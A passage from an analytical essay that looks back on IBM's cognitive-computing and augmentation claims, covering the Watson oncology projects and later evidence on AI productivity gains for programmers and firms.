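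In January 2017 Banavar signed the Asilomar principles, 23 statements on AI from a conference that month. Conn (2017) asked him about several of them in *Guruduth Banavar Interview*. He strongly agreed that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, and he didn't want anyone to assume an upper limit on what machines could do, but he considered autonomous AI "too far out". That same month IBM said in its principles for the cognitive era that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and that this view was based on science as well as principle. IBM's statement is consistent with Banavar's refusal to assume an upper limit only if "realistically" means "soon".

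Banavar also told Conn that people have a fundamental right to control how AI builds a "persona" of them from their data. Fifteen months earlier, Hamm had advertised systems that used social networks to draw "pinpoint-accurate profiles" of customers and their attitudes. In February 2017, Banavar asked on IBM's blog how developers could ensure that AI would augment people's skills "rather than obviate them". He would hardly have needed to ask this if augmentation followed from the design.

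Spohrer commented earlier and more briefly, listing three threats in an appendix to the May 2014 draft. The first was to privacy, safety and security, from governments, businesses, criminals or terrorists, and the second was to jobs. The third was to "species security", for which he cited Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot Eliza and became a critic of AI, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned in 2000 that new technologies might make humans extinct.

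So Spohrer, unlike Kelly, named the largest risk, and he did so a year and a half before the article appeared. He answered all three threats in one sentence, saying that by the law of comparative advantage everybody gains most when everybody improves. This is an incomplete answer on jobs, and it hardly works for the other two threats, because comparative advantage describes parties who trade. A thief with a better cog doesn't trade with his victim, and a machine able to take what it needs would have no reason to trade with people. Spohrer also classed the threats as "non-technical issues", whereas Russell and colleagues thought much of the necessary work was computer science.

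Spohrer was less committed than IBM to the idea that cogs are only tools. In service-science.info's *Cogs, Cognitive Systems, and Service Systems*, he compared them to pets that understand language, and then to "a new species, without rights or responsibilities". He did not rule out that they might one day have both.

### Was "cognitive" the right word?

Some AI researchers objected to IBM's language more than to its plans. Roger Schank, who had worked on language understanding since the 1960s, was the angriest. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, Schank (2015) responded to an advertisement in which Watson tells Bob Dylan that his main themes are that "time passes" and "love fades". Schank wrote that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" doesn't mention Vietnam or civil rights, so a program that counts words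 would miss what it is about. He wrote that "Watson is a fraud", but allowed that its word-crunching might have value for some people.

Schank had his own stake in the word "cognitive", having founded a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981. He was also unfair to the engineers, because the Jeopardy! machine did more than count words. One of its scorers could distinguish "Ford pardoned Nixon" from "Nixon pardoned Ford". The new AI winter he predicted never came. But he was right about the marketing. An IBM vice president had told Adweek, a trade magazine, that customers could "outthink cancer", and nothing Watson had done by 2015 justified that claim.

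In *Strong Cognitive Symbiosis*, Veres (2017) made the complaint more calmly. He quoted IBM's promotional claim that cognitive computers learn "much in the same way humans do" and compared it with published accounts of how Watson worked. He argued that people are very unlikely to reason as Watson did, by searching databases and sifting the results statistically. Veres supported augmentation. He wanted software that makes up for the weak points of human thinking, and believed that designers could do this better if they were honest about how differently machines work.

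One of Veres's examples is a person who plans to go to the river bank and, if the line isn't too long, to picnic by the water. Somebody who knows that several banks have just opened along the river will understand that the person means a financial bank, even though "river", "picnic" and "water" all suggest the riverside. Veres doubted that statistical methods could handle such sentences, but later language models have proved him wrong. His practical warning has held up better. He cited experiments in which adding one key word made a program misclassify a text that people still read correctly. A lawyer who believes that her assistant reads as she does won't think to check for such mistakes.

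IBM defended "cognitive" as the modest choice. Banavar argued that "artificial intelligence" had historically meant copying human thought, and that "cognitive computing" or "augmented intelligence" better described systems meant to support it. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, gave the same reason, according to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*: "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence." This reasoning is a decent defence of "augmented" but a poor one of "cognitive", which is a word about minds, and it doesn't cover "outthink" at all.

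IBM still says that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. Its *Principles for Trust and Transparency* begin with that statement, and *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) quotes a company definition of systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities".

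## Did the predicted gains arrive?

Spohrer and Banavar predicted that suppliers would sell AI abilities as services, that professionals who used them would get more done, and that industries and whole economies would grow as a result. Any of these predictions could come true without the others. As of December 2026, companies buy AI as a service, though seldom in the form IBM was selling in 2015. There is good evidence that it helps programmers, whose output is easy to count, but little evidence that it has made whole industries grow.

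### Watson in the cancer clinic

Medicine was IBM's showcase for Watson. In 2012 the company began a project with MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, to teach Watson to recommend treatments and match patients to clinical trials. Ars Technica reported that by September 2016 the hospital had paid IBM about $39 million and the consulting firm PwC nearly $23 million, and IBM had ended its support. The agreement then in force still prohibited doctors from using the system to treat patients.

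University auditors mostly blamed the hospital's management. Lynda Chin, who led the project, classed it as research, so the hospital's computing department didn't oversee it. The team switched from leukemia to lung cancer. Then the hospital changed its medical records software, and Watson could not work with the new system. In its *Annual Audit Report* (2017), the University of Texas System reported, without naming the project, that the hospital's purchasing procedures were adequate but staff had not applied them consistently. Chin rejected the criticism and questioned the auditors' objectivity. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) put the total spending at $62.1 million.

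*Watson cancer research runs into trouble* (2017) reports that IBM told the technology site Engadget it was "proud" of the work and cited 90 percent accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions. The oncology staff who gave the auditors that figure, which came from an internal pilot, also said that the system needed significant updating before they could test it further. The auditors stressed that they were not judging Watson's abilities, so their report is weak evidence that the technology failed. It better shows how much work is needed to turn a machine ability into a useful assistant, since even a very good system is useless if it can't read the patient's current record.

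A parallel project at Memorial Sloan Kettering did lead to a product, Watson for Oncology, which hospitals began to use in 2015. It sorted a patient's possible treatments into three groups: recommended, for consideration, and not recommended. Researchers, mostly in Asia, then compared its advice with the choices of a hospital's own panel of cancer specialists. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine of these studies, covering 2,463 patients. Watson had placed the panel's choice in one of its top two groups in 81.5 percent of the cases with suitable data. Agreement fell to 52.7 percent when only "recommended" treatments counted.

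Neither number measures whether Watson helps patients. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the system's recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Studies in Korea and China therefore measured how often local doctors chose the same treatments as the trainers would have. Two groups of doctors can agree on the wrong treatment, or disagree about two treatments that work equally well.

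Agreement also depended heavily on which drugs a country used. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reported 96.4 percent agreement on lung cancer at one Indian hospital, but a Chinese study that Zhou and colleagues included found only 65.8 percent. The Chinese researchers calculated that adding two treatments common in China would raise their figure to 93.2 percent, without any improvement in how the system judged patients.

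Some of the disagreements suggest what the doctors added. Watson ruled out a standard drug combination for a colon cancer patient because of a poor kidney test result. The panel suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later, got a better result and went ahead with the drugs. Another patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The usual cancer treatment could have made the tuberculosis spread fast enough to kill him, so his doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

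One study, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), did measure survival. It followed 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, and Watson's recommendations matched the panel's for 54.5 percent of them. Those patients survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the rest, and a large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for cancer stage. But the doctors entered the cases into Watson after the panel had chosen the treatments, so its advice can't have helped anybody in the study. The treatments Watson recommended may have been better, or doctors may have departed from standard treatment more often with patients who were already doing badly. A trial that gave Watson to some doctors at random could separate these explanations, but none of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues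 combined was randomised.

After further press criticism, in which some IBM employees had called the system "very limited", the company defended it by saying that it had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. Those figures measure use, whereas Kelly's standard for cognitive systems had been cured diseases and saved lives. In 2022 IBM sold the assets of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed the business Merative. The reported price was about $1 billion, a quarter of what IBM had spent on the business.

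### The service arrived in another form

Large language models made cognition as a service work. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and their suppliers then train them further to follow instructions. One model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write software, because each task can be done by producing suitable text.

In 2015, an insurer's developer who wanted to list the complaints in a customer's letter had to look through IBM's catalogue of narrow services, each trained for one task. If none of them listed complaints, somebody had to collect examples and train a system, and Pesenti had found that customers often lacked the data. With a language model, the developer sends the letter through an API with the instruction "List the complaints in this letter". If the insurer later decides that it only cares about late payments, the developer can rewrite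 the instruction without retraining the model.

This solves much of the problem of fit, which had made Watson so expensive to adapt, but not all of it. A language model doesn't have an insurer's unpublished rules until somebody supplies them, and incompatible records software would have stopped it at MD Anderson as well. Watson also ranked its answers and stated its confidence in them, whereas a language model usually writes a single fluent answer that can sound just as sure when it is wrong.

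IBM also changed course. It was right about the market, but its watsonx platform, launched in May 2023, offers other companies' language models alongside IBM's. Customers can train these models further on their own data.

Demand for AI is broad. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey between May and June. Nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. About a fifth said that running costs had limited their use of it. Those costs include charges for tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers use to measure a model's work, so these customers pay for cognition somewhat as they pay for electricity.

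### What programmers got done

Programming is the best place to look for gains, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. Because the companies gave out access at random, the difference can't be due to keener or better programmers choosing to use the assistant.

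The most detailed evidence on agents, newer tools that write and edit whole pieces of software, comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for output to double within twelve months. The chief measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

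Output across the firm was rising anyway, so He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Starting to use the tools raised output by about 12 percent, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46 percent by April 2026 on their main estimate. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave averages of roughly 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. That is reasonable, but the study still doesn't support the claim that AI doubled output.

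The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The firm was also close to an ideal case because it put no limit on AI spending, and the monthly bill for one of its tools rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months. Even so, the estimated gain from AI was only 12 percent in code repositories created before 2022, which could be due to chance, compared with 44 percent in newer ones. A lot of professional work resembles the older repositories.

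With all this new code, the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 percent, so the tools that augmented the people writing code also replaced part of the reviewers' work. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and reveals little about how hard the code will be to maintain. By April 2026 AI had written about nine in ten of the changes, and nearly a third of all changes had no human reviewer.

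Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to where software reaches its users. They matched more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier, to avoid comparing them with people who might be using AI privately. Developers using every kind of tool, including agents that work on an assigned task without supervision, saved 180 percent more sets of code changes, worked on 50 percent more projects, and published 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that other people can install. Four large app stores received more new apps overall, but total use of new apps did not rise.

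Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Code is of little use until people have reviewed it, combined it with other code and decided to release it. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and this human work is 0.25. The number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. To see how strong the effect is, suppose that code $C$ and human review $H$ both start at 1 and matter equally. Finished output is then

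$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, because the reviewers are no faster than before. If the result has to go through a second human stage of the same kind, the most that unlimited code can add is 10 percent. (The equal weights are illustrative; Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to data.) The way out is to speed up the human stages or automate them, as the firm in He and colleagues' study was doing with review.

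Banavar had also expected AI to bring ordinary professionals closer to the best ones, but the results conflict. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most but the experienced got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority. They also cite earlier research on writing and customer support, in which the least experienced workers gained most. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, which Demirer and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI agents, though the tools have improved a great deal since then. The levelling Banavar expected seems to depend on the job, and probably on whether a beginner can tell a good answer from a bad one.

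Most studies of other work, including law, consulting and customer support, have found gains of 15 to 50 percent on particular tasks, according to Demirer and colleagues' survey of the research. They warn that software is AI's most advanced application and that their own figures may not apply to other fields.

### From the office to the economy

Spohrer's calculation about world GDP assumed that a cog would make each employee of the largest companies twice as productive. The software firm had unlimited tools and a public target, and its count of pull requests doubled. Even there, the increase that He and colleagues attribute to AI was about half as large as the productivity gain Spohrer assumed.

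Across many industries, the productivity gains that people report from AI have mostly not shown up in their employers' profits. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80 percent of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. Only 37 percent said that it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its effect significant. These figures are unaudited opinions, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells advice on how to close the gap. Still, the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues describe would produce this pattern.

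Profit is an imperfect guide to GDP. If every insurer halves the cost of handling claims and competition forces them to cut prices, customers gain but profits may not change. If one insurer uses AI to win customers from another, its profit rises but the economy is no larger. Spohrer and Banavar's forecast for GDP runs until about the end of the 2020s, so it hasn't failed yet. But the company evidence doesn't show the broad rise in output that would have to come first.

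So far, fewer employers have reduced their workforce because of AI than expected to. In 2025, 32 percent of survey respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. This is consistent with AI augmenting workers, but also with AI replacing them more slowly than expected. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39 percent.

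### Forecasts with dates

Spohrer and Banavar cited a forecast by Gartner, a market research company, that 10 percent of computers would be learning by 2017. Whether it came true depends on what counts as learning. Many phones in 2017 could recognise speech using software that had been trained on examples at a data centre, and if those phones count, the forecast was probably too low. It looks far too high if a computer had to keep learning from its user, as Spohrer required of an assistant.

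In slides from 2016, Spohrer made a clearer prediction that AI would answer textbook questions as well as an average student in 2025 and as well as an average faculty member in 2035. The 2035 date was much too late for mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. They earned a gold-medal score without human help and within the contest's nine-hour limit. Olympiad problems are much harder than textbook questions, and many mathematics professors would struggle to solve five of them in that time.

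Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, whereas nobody can check a cancer treatment that way before the patient takes it. This may explain why Spohrer was too cautious about what machines would be able to do, while IBM was far too optimistic about what they would do for hospitals.

### Spohrer's later views

In 2018 or later, Spohrer revisited the subject in *Service System Evolution in the Era of AI*, on service-science.info. He still expected AI to progress from tool to mediator, and he compared the trust this would require to the trust people place in a doctor, lawyer or spouse who makes decisions for them. He wrote that a person then held the final authority in every business and government. But he thought society might one day give AI systems rights and responsibilities, once enough of them were capable of being accountable for their actions,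 and that such a system could then hold that authority. This goes well beyond the 2015 assistant, which advised professionals but left the decisions to them.

He also expected AI to reverse part of the long growth of organisations. People had divided expertise among specialists and built companies to coordinate them, and AI could put general expertise back into one place, such as a phone. His example is a family farm whose robots can repair themselves. The example fits poorly with the forecast about GDP, because GDP mostly counts what people buy and sell. A farmer who no longer needs to pay a mechanic is better off, but GDP no longer includes the mechanic's bill.
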